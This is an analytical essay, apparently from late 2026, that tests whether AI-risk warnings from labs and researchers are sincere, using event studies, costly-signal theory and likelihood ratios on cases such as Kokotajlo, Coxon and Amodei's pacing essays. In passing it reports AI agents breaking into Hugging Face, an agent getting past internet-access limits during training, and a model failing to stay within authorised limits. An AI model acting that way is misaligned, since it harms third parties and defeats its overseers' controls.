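The SB 1047 row is the most informative. The bill would have bound the largest developers and exempted start-ups that trained cheaper models, so opposing it was in the large companies' interest, and three of the four did. Meta's opposition matched its leader's reassuring public statements. OpenAI's leaders had warned of extinction and still opposed the bill, which seems inconsistent but doesn't prove that they were pretending. OpenAI said that the federal government should set such rules, and people who fear AI can dislike a particular law.

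Of the four companies, Anthropic is the hardest to explain as only wanting fewer rules. But it gave up less by supporting regulation than it might appear. It gave a cautiously favourable verdict on SB 1047 only after legislators had softened the bill, partly at its request. By the time it endorsed SB 53, it had been publishing its own safety policy for two years. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would have to change little while their competitors would have to catch up. This motive would explain the endorsement of SB 53 as well as sincere concern does.

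The accord doesn't distinguish among the four, because they all signed it. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing the safety of AI systems (Los Angeles Times), so the auditors would also lack an agreed standard. An expert in Wei's study had made a related complaint that the voluntary promises of 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

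The companies differ more clearly in their election spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of separate state laws. Meta has set up its own groups to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Brockman's gifts are his own, so a careful analyst would not record them as OpenAI's position. But they show that a company can issue warnings while one of its leaders pays to limit the laws those warnings might lead to.

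### What share prices can show

Investors also try to work out who gains from a warning, and they bet money on the answer. An event study measures how far a share price moves beyond what the wider market would predict. On any day,

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return and M is the market's. The researcher uses data from an earlier period to estimate α, the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β, the share's sensitivity to the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days.

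Suppose a lab's chief executive unexpectedly warns of catastrophe on a Tuesday, and a listed chipmaker's stock has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Wednesday | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.8% |
| Thursday | +0.2% | +0.3% | 0.0% | −0.3% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 3.0%. If the share's abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percentage points a day, they vary by about 2 × √3 = 3.5 points over three days, so a rise of 3.0% is unremarkable. An average rise of 3.0% after 25 separate warnings would be very hard to attribute to chance, because the typical error in the average would be only 0.7 points.

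A single company's rise would be consistent with several explanations, so the researcher should compare three kinds of company. In the next table, "rents" means the extra profit a firm earns because others can't compete with it.

| What investors conclude from the warning | Large labs | New rivals | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents: rules will keep competitors out | Up | Down | Unclear |
| Hype: AI is more powerful and valuable than they thought | Up | Up | Up |
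| Real danger: accidents, strict rules or a slowdown are more likely | Down | Down | Down |

The effect on rivals matters most because it distinguishes rents from hype. Under the rents explanation, suppliers could gain or lose, because the large labs might buy more chips while their rivals bought fewer.

Most of the rivals have no listed shares, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any during the disputes of September 2026. A researcher could look at the share prices of listed technology companies that have invested in these labs, but the effect would be small. If a stake in a lab made up 5% of an investor's value and a warning raised the lab's worth by 10%, the investor's shares should rise by 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily price changes.

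*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies whose shares are more and less sensitive to AI developments. When one of five leading developers released a major model, the more sensitive group outperformed the other by 1.7% over about a week. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. A warning that works as hype should produce a similar pattern, because investors would treat it as news of a more capable product.

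Investors seem to respond differently to different kinds of talk about AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and found that exposure to different types affected returns differently. At least one type appeared to matter to investors. The news behind it was closely related to governance and regulation, and more of that news tended to mean clearer policy. An event study should therefore separate a general warning about extinction from a request for a specific law.

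The test also needs a comparison group of companies that the news shouldn't affect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share trading around an AI-related event on 24 February 2026. Trading in companies that sell technology services rose sharply, but trading in the comparison group rose almost as much, so something else may have been affecting the whole market that day. A study of warnings from autumn 2026 could easily have the same problem, because those warnings often came out within days of a security incident or a political announcement.

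Even a perfect event study would measure what investors expect from a warning, which may differ from what the speaker intended. If Anthropic had been publicly traded when Jacob Coxon resigned and its shares had risen, the rise would not show that he meant to promote the company. A warning intended to raise the share price might also lower it. The most useful result would be a consistent fall, because executives who kept issuing warnings that they knew cost shareholders money would be hard to accuse of promoting the stock.

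### Does industry money change what researchers say?

Many academics depend on industry for money, computing power or a second job, even though they have no share price to protect. Companies could pay academics to change what they say, or could pay those who already say what the companies want. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call the second method industrial selection, and it works without corrupting anyone.

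For example, imagine 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, 50 of whom think AI is dangerous. A company gives grants to 20 of the unworried ones, who can then write three papers a year each. The worried researchers still write 50 papers, but the unworried ones now write 90, so the share of papers by worried researchers falls from 50% to 36%. Nobody has changed their mind, so a study that compared each researcher's views before and after the grants would find no effect.

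A funder could produce alarm through the same kind of selection by choosing only researchers who are already worried. Foundations concerned about AI safety may do this, and so might a lab that wants academic support for its warnings.

Two 2025 studies measured industry funding and employment in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The field's main scientific association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences.

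Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers that acknowledged company funding at ten leading AI conferences. Their share reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company funding may have brought these papers more attention, or companies may have chosen to fund the best researchers.

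Both studies counted employers, funding and citations. Neither measured whether the authors became more or less worried about AI, and most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with catastrophe. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest the better test of comparing the same authors before and after they join a company. A researcher could improve on it by rating what applicants for company grants said about the dangers of AI, then comparing those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. This would show whether money changes people's views, but not whether companies choose people for their views.

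Evidence from other fields gives reason to expect industry funding to have some effect. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high in studies funded entirely by industry as in studies with no industry funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a subtler way to get reassuring results. Researchers at Meta once used a lenient statistical standard when looking for benefits of its platform, but later research with the company on possible harms to democracy used a much stricter one. The later research found that people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less, a result that was insignificant under the strict standard but would have been significant under the lenient one. There can be good reasons to use a stricter standard when a study tests many things at once, but the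 difference in this case favoured the company.

Nearly all of these examples make a product look safer. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern in tobacco and climate change, where companies funded doubt and argued against acting without more evidence. They see a possible parallel in a 2024 article that called for strong evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI policies. Five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A later version noted that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. Casper and colleagues themselves want governments to act sooner, and they acknowledge that those who call for more evidence are a varied group.

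If AI follows this history, industry money should make academics less likely to warn about danger. A warning from a professor with a company grant would then be slightly more credible than the same warning from a professor without one. AI labs may be an exception, since some of their leaders warn about their own product, which tobacco executives rarely did.

### Would warning people be a sensible plot?

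One of Alexander's objections to the capture theory was that the plot would be very stupid. Legislators might believe a company's warnings and respond with something much worse for the company than a licence.

Whether he is right depends on how well the company can control that response. Suppose its warnings add 20 percentage points to the chance of a law that keeps out rivals, which would be worth $5 billion to the company. They also add 5 points to the chance of a law that stops its main work, which would cost it $50 billion. The expected gain is $1 billion and the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the company should expect to lose money from the plot. If the warnings add only 1 point to the chance of the second law, the expected loss falls to $0.5 billion and the company should expect to profit.

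OpenAI's experience in Europe suggests that companies have some influence over the laws that govern them, but public panic is harder to control than negotiations over EU law. Anthropic's prospectus lists its executives' warnings as a business risk, which suggests that its lawyers, at least, don't regard them as free publicity. But executives can misjudge their own interests, so showing that it would be foolish to seek favorable laws by alarming the public doesn't quite prove that nobody tried.

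A company might have the more modest aim of preventing a strict rule by supporting a mild one. Suppose the mild rule would cost it $2 billion and the strict one $10 billion, and that passing the mild rule would end the threat of the strict one. A company that cared only about money would support the mild rule whenever it thought the chance of the strict one was above 20%. It wouldn't need to exaggerate the danger, because it could agree with people who were already frightened. Daniel Kokotajlo accuses the labs of roughly this when he complains that their talk dissipates political will.

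If this theory is right, a company that supports a mild law only to avoid a strict one should lose interest in the mild law once the threat of the strict one disappears. Trump's presidency is a partial test, because he has opposed new AI rules and Anthropic has kept asking for them. A company might still be preparing for a less friendly Congress after the midterm elections, so its position should be more informative once the results are known.

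Another check is whether a company wants a mild federal bill to set a minimum that states may exceed or a limit that they may not. A company that wants to block strict laws needs the limit, while one that sincerely fears catastrophe should at least be willing to accept the minimum. But a sincere company might also ask for the limit to avoid having to follow 50 different state laws. To tell these motives apart, an observer could ask whether the company would accept a single national law as strict as the toughest state's. A company that refused could not cite inconsistent state rules as its reason.

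## Weighing what a speaker gives up

A company that accepted one national law as strict as the toughest state's would have to live with its restrictions for years, so its acceptance would be harder to fake than another essay about danger. Individuals sometimes give up shares or a job when they issue warnings. Such an act is a costly signal if it persuades because someone without the claimed belief or intention would not find the sacrifice worthwhile. Giving up something that looks valuable isn't enough by itself, because an employee who expects to lose her job next month gives up very little by resigning in protest, however large her salary.

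### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence used education to show when a signal is reliable in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose employers can't see which workers are able, and pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of schooling costs an able worker 0.5 in effort and fees, and a less able worker 1. If employers require 1.5 units, an able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1, while a less able worker would have to spend 1.5. Only able workers get the diploma, so employers can rely on it even if the schooling taught nothing. If employers required only 0.8 units, less able workers would also gain from getting the diploma, and employers could no longer use it to identify able workers.

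Resignations work similarly. Suppose the hypothetical head of safety would lose $1 million in shares by quitting to warn the public, and would gain $0.3 million in speaking fees and better job offers. The freedom to repeat her warnings is worth another $1.2 million to her if she believes them, and nothing if she doesn't.

| $ million | Believes the warning | Doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares given up | −1.0 | −1.0 |
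| Fees and job offers | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Freedom to warn | +1.2 | 0 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.7 |

She resigns only if she believes the warning, so her resignation is good evidence of belief. But suppose donors say they will fund an institute for the next person who quits, raising her rewards from $0.3 million to $1.1 million. The totals become +1.3 if she believes the warning and +0.1 if she doesn't, so she would resign either way. If the rewards stayed at $0.3 million but her shares were worth $2 million, the totals would be −0.5 and −1.7. She would then stay either way, so an observer couldn't conclude from her staying that she wasn't worried.

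What matters is what the speaker expected to gain and lose when she decided to speak. An unexpected book contract a year later doesn't weaken the evidence, and a loss she feared but escaped still counts.

The same arithmetic applies to a lab. If it would lose $50 million in sales by delaying a model but gain $80 million in contracts from cautious customers, it will delay the model even if its managers see no danger.

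### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer politically, reputationally or financially "if they back down". The report describes four kinds. The last column of the table adds what each might look like for someone who warns about AI.

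| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | For someone who warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, after breaking a public promise | Public commitments to test AI models | A lab promises to stop training if a named test goes badly |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities | An employee resigns and forfeits shares |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | A lab admits outside inspectors every year |
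| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning it back | Investments in models that people can interpret more easily | A lab funds safety research that may also improve its product |

Reducible costs are the weakest of these as evidence of sincerity, because a lab that expects to earn the money back doesn't need to believe in the danger to spend it. Tying hands is good evidence only if the audience remembers the lab's promise and would punish the lab for dropping it.

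CSET wrote its report mainly for governments that want to avoid misreading one another, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models. CSET judged that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, largely failed as a signal. It presented Anthropic as the better example because the company had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had some reason not to praise a competitor.

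Anthropic chose that delay, and its rivals did not share the loss. However, outsiders can't easily tell a company that waits for safety from one whose product isn't ready, and a reputation for care may have brought Anthropic customers later. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

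When Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in 2024, he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's exit letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If that estimate and the $2 million value for his equity in TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* are both right, the family would have had roughly $350,000 left.

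OpenAI eventually dropped the terms and he kept the equity, but he could not have counted on this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been very afraid, and that he and his wife had talked it over for a while, consulted friends and gotten legal advice. He had expected a small news story and some applause from people in AI safety.

Kokotajlo could also have spoken out while giving up less. He recalled a "very strong argument" for signing anyway and criticising OpenAI later, since the company would hardly dare to sue. Someone who only wanted to publish criticism might well have done that. His refusal suggests that he also disliked making a promise he meant to break, or feared the legal consequences, which he said weighed heavily on him.

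One of Kokotajlo's reasons comes close to meeting Spence's condition. He expected superintelligent AI to transform the world, probably by the end of the decade, and wondered what good the extra money would do him afterwards. If he thought there was a 70% chance that money would soon stop mattering, $2 million was worth about $0.6 million to him. The shares were easier for him to give up than for a colleague who expected a long and ordinary retirement, just as schooling is easier for an able worker. This makes his refusal better evidence of his beliefs, but a smaller sacrifice than it looks. He also said that his family already had plenty of money.

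Refusing also had possible rewards. simeon_c started the thread to ask whether funders of AI safety could repay Kokotajlo, partly to encourage others to refuse. Another commenter thought that having signed such an agreement should probably disqualify people from leading AI safety organisations, which would make refusal useful for a career in the field. If funders always repaid people like Kokotajlo, more employees could afford to speak, but their refusals would be weaker evidence of what they believed. However, the offer came after his decision. He also wrote in the thread that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say yet and was "a bit scared of media attention", which one wouldn't expect from someone seeking fame.

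People who signed may still have been worried. Kokotajlo knew several who had signed on their last day without reading all the pages. He also thought that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI employee who refused, had given up more than he had. Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year and had no vested equity, but OpenAI offered to let him keep some if he signed. As far as Kokotajlo knew, Aschenbrenner never got it.

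The refusal is strong evidence that Kokotajlo badly wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, but much weaker evidence for his estimate that AI has an 80% chance of killing everyone. Someone who put the chance at 10%, or who mainly objected to companies silencing their staff, could have made the same choice.

### Coxon leaves two months early

Jacob Coxon had no vested Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026, because he had worked there for four months and equity began vesting after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. The article gives no value for the equity. Alexander says Coxon was "likely" giving up millions of dollars, which is a guess, though a plausible one for a researcher at a company about to sell shares.

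The word "equity" can also make two different amounts sound alike. Suppose Coxon's grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years. He would have collected $500,000 by waiting two more months. He would have had to work at Anthropic for another three and a half years to collect the other $3.5 million, and he can now earn money elsewhere during that time. The amount he gave up by leaving in September instead of November was therefore closer to $500,000 than to $4 million.

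The timing is still fairly good evidence against a purely selfish motive. A publicity-seeker could have waited two months for the shares to vest and then published the same post. He might have feared that attention would fade after the summer's security incidents, but the wait was short and the shares may have been worth a lot of money.

Coxon still had a financial interest, because he held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares would gain value if his warning made all AI companies look more powerful, and they might gain if it damaged a competitor. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and a forced slowdown would probably lower OpenAI's value, so his remaining stake gave him no clear reason to issue the warning.

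His earlier job change supports the same conclusion. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* (roughly, "'They are gambling with our lives': a mathematician sounds the alarm on artificial intelligence") reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. The Polish report, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, calls him one of the first people to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI.

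Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, so the small number of departures doesn't show that few people were worried. The two seem to have agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether to keep working at a company that builds AI. Coxon's sacrifice is therefore better evidence of his view of the race between labs than of how likely he thinks extinction is. It also doesn't prove that Anthropic had done anything wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future.

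### Six experts and their retirement savings

People also make sacrifices in private, where they have less reason to perform. If AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years, saving for old age seems wasteful. In November 2026, Mint summarised a Business Insider report on how six AI safety experts manage their own money.

| Expert | Estimate of the danger | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Saves for retirement |
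| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Has changed major personal and professional plans |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Stopped paying into his pension about ten years ago |
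| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Extinction possible, a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Has not changed his investments |

The savers may still believe their own estimates. Money saved for retirement is only useful to people who survive, and they may need it badly. Yampolskiy reasons that even a small chance of survival makes financial security important. His 99.9% also covers a whole century. If the risk were the same every year, he would still have a 25% chance of being alive in 20 years (0.001 to the power of 0.2).

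Gleave saves more because he thinks AI may take people's jobs. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone earns 100 now, expects an income of y in retirement, and has a chance q of living to see it. If doubling her spending improves her life by the same amount in either period, and savings earn no interest, she should save

s = (100q − y) / (1 + q)

| What she expects | q | y | Saves |
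|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, and a pension of 40 | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 50% chance of extinction, and a pension of 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 7 |
| 50% chance of extinction, and no other income if she survives | 0.5 | 0 | 33 |

If a speaker fears only extinction, her saving falls from 30 to 7. If she also expects AI to leave her without an income, she saves more than someone who isn't worried at all. A large pension contribution is therefore weak evidence that a speaker thinks extinction is unlikely.

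Stopping saving for retirement is better evidence, because someone who expected to grow old would be making a painful mistake. Soares stopped about a decade ago, when he left Google, long before extinction became a popular subject for interviews. But people fail to save for many reasons, and all six men described their finances to a reporter, so their behaviour wasn't quite private. According to the report, their views don't necessarily represent those of other AI researchers.

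### When a company pays

A company's sacrifice is harder to interpret than a person's. It helps to ask whether the company chose to make it, whether an incident forced it, and whether rivals gave something up too.

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the broader pause to an agent that had got past limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI's rivals were free to continue, so the pauses could have weakened its competitive position.

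But incidents prompted both pauses. A chief executive who dismissed the risk of human extinction would still want to stop agents from attacking other companies, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought its controls were inadequate, but weak evidence that it feared for humanity. If the repairs took two weeks and the company paused for five, the extra three weeks would be more informative about its motives, because the repairs didn't require them.

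The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks more voluntary, because no outside victim forced it. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. However, customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Cancelling a faulty product is responsible, but it doesn't show that a company fears the technology.

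Altman also gave safety as his main reason for not listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (roughly, "How a 27-year-old researcher's tweet managed to delay a trillion-dollar listing"), the sale could have raised at least $60 billion. Giving up that money for good would be a huge sacrifice, but a company that delays a sale can still hold it later, perhaps at a higher valuation. Globes also says OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing while Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Raising money to build AI faster is in some tension with that call, but a company can need money even if it wants everyone to go slower.

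Anthropic made a different sacrifice in its conflict with the US government. It lost its contract because it wanted to rule out using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the military would not accept those limits. No accident forced Anthropic to take this position, and a rival could hope to win the work it lost. By these standards, this was the most convincing corporate sacrifice of the year, although the company also gained some admiration from customers and recruits.

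But what Anthropic gave up was for its refusal to help with certain military uses, so it shows how strongly the company held its position on weapons and surveillance. It doesn't show how strongly the company believes its warnings about superintelligence, because someone's willingness to arm the military needn't depend on whether they fear extinction.

### "If we stop, others will build it"

The companies kept building, which counts against all these sacrifices. Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, and their companies have since released a series of much more capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies expected to reach human-level AI within the decade, but none scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential disaster. In the December edition, the institute judged that the companies' commitment to safety still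 lagged far behind their ambitions. The institute isn't neutral, since it organised the 2023 pause letter, and its evidence stops at November 2025.

In a forum essay, Leahy and Gabe accuse many company leaders of saying only in private that AI progress should stop in a saner world, because saying so publicly would hurt their ability to race. If this is right, the leaders' public warnings were milder than their private views. The accusation is somewhat dated, since Amodei and Altman both publicly supported a slowdown in 2026.

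The usual reply is that a lab that stops alone only lets someone less careful take the lead. Coxon described this reasoning in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (roughly, "Blood-curdling AI confession") translated into Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Coxon considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and thought agreements between American labs had become more feasible.

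The reply could also be sincere but wrong. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing isn't even in the racers' own interest. They think its defenders underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

Comparing two hypothetical labs can show what would expose an excuse. A reluctant lab races only because its rival does, while an eager lab wants to win. The table shows how each lab would rate each outcome from 0 to 10.

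| Outcome | Reluctant lab | Eager lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3 | 5 |
| It stops and the rival races | 1 | 0 |
| It races and the rival stops | 5 | 10 |
| Both stop | 8 | 4 |

The reluctant lab and the eager lab both race while the rival races, and both can give the same explanation. They behave differently only if the rival stops. The reluctant lab then prefers to stop too (8 against 5), while the eager lab continues (10 against 4).

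OpenAI's pauses gave its competitors a small version of this choice. A lab that used those weeks to catch up would have weakened its claim to be racing reluctantly. But the pauses were temporary and OpenAI had made them alone, so even a reluctant lab might have feared that a third company, perhaps in China, would carry on. A better test would be an advance offer to stop if rivals did, specifying which rivals, what checks the lab would accept and the date it would stop. A lab eager to race could safely make this offer only if it was sure the others would refuse.

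Fear of falling behind may justify matching a competitor's speed, but not speeding up when a lab already has a comfortable lead. It doesn't explain a poor safety plan either, because a lab can write a better plan without stopping its training. The D grades are therefore harder for the companies to explain than their decision to keep building.

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. Outsiders could check this if labs disclosed their old internal forecasts of what rivals would build and when. Honest forecasters would sometimes overestimate a rival's progress and sometimes underestimate it. If a lab's forecasts nearly always overestimated rivals' progress, and the lab kept using them to argue for more speed, its fear of losing the race would look more like an excuse.

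## Combining the tests on one statement, Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's September essay is a good statement for combining the tests because he asked for specific things and his company has since had time to act on some of them. The probabilities and ratios used below to judge his motives are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

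### What he claimed and asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

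He also explained why he hadn't asked for this earlier. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment by studying them. This may explain why someone who worried about superintelligence in 2013 waited until 2026.

He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
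|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check each lab's safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Rival labs, with government support for some agreements |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The United States, China and others |

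The condition on the middle step could be an excuse, but the legal obstacle is real. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver. Ten months earlier, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described fear of breaking antitrust law inside the labs and mentioned that Anthropic wanted regulators to issue guidance.

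Still, the step Anthropic took alone in September, promising to let outsiders watch it, was the one least likely to slow it down. The limits on its speed depended on other people. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### What Anthropic did next

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and said it would fund the work. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the labs they examine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

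Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is closer to what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish.

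METR also ran a separate study that bears directly on Amodei's first claim. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published their report on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

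So Amodei seems to have been right that development had sped up at his own company. The evidence for the rest of the industry is weaker. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its rate of progress. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement.

Outsiders can't properly check the report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies including Anthropic, stated that no one had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted.

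METR's own motives therefore matter. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

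On the other side, METR has criticised Anthropic when agreement would have been easier. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying in November that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the speed-up. Results that surprise the people who report them are usually a little more believable, and in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

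Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, after the midterm elections and after Anthropic's shares had begun trading on Nasdaq. He asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace the frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

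He also wanted the federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes both passages. These positions are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic supports a mild law only to block strict ones.

This time Anthropic also slowed itself down. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company put off pre-training its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

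### How likelihood ratios work

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. An observer writes her starting opinion as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose she thinks Amodei's essay was equally likely to be a sincere report or to serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that he was already discussing the danger in 2013. She guesses that 40% of sincere speakers in his position would have left an early record like that, compared with 20% of commercially motivated ones. The ratio of these guesses is 2, so her odds become 2 to 1, and the probability of sincerity rises from 50% to 67% if these are the only two options. Guesses of 4% and 2% would give the same result because their ratio is also 2.

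Evidence that feels important, such as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, can have a likelihood ratio of about 1. A company might redact the report to protect its trade secrets or to avoid helping others build AI faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both reasons in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If each kind of company would redact with probability 0.8, the redactions are not evidence of which kind Anthropic is. They only make METR's conclusions harder to check.

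### Five findings and one result

In this comparison of all five explanations, "sincere report" means that nothing inflated the essay's warning, and each other explanation means that the motive it names inflated the warning the most. The table shows how probable each finding is under each explanation, relative to its probability under "sincere report". The numbers are illustrative.

| Finding | Sincere | Policy | Career | Conformity | Capture |
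|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He worried about superintelligence in 2013 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The prospectus is calmer than his public statements | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He wants federal law to be a minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
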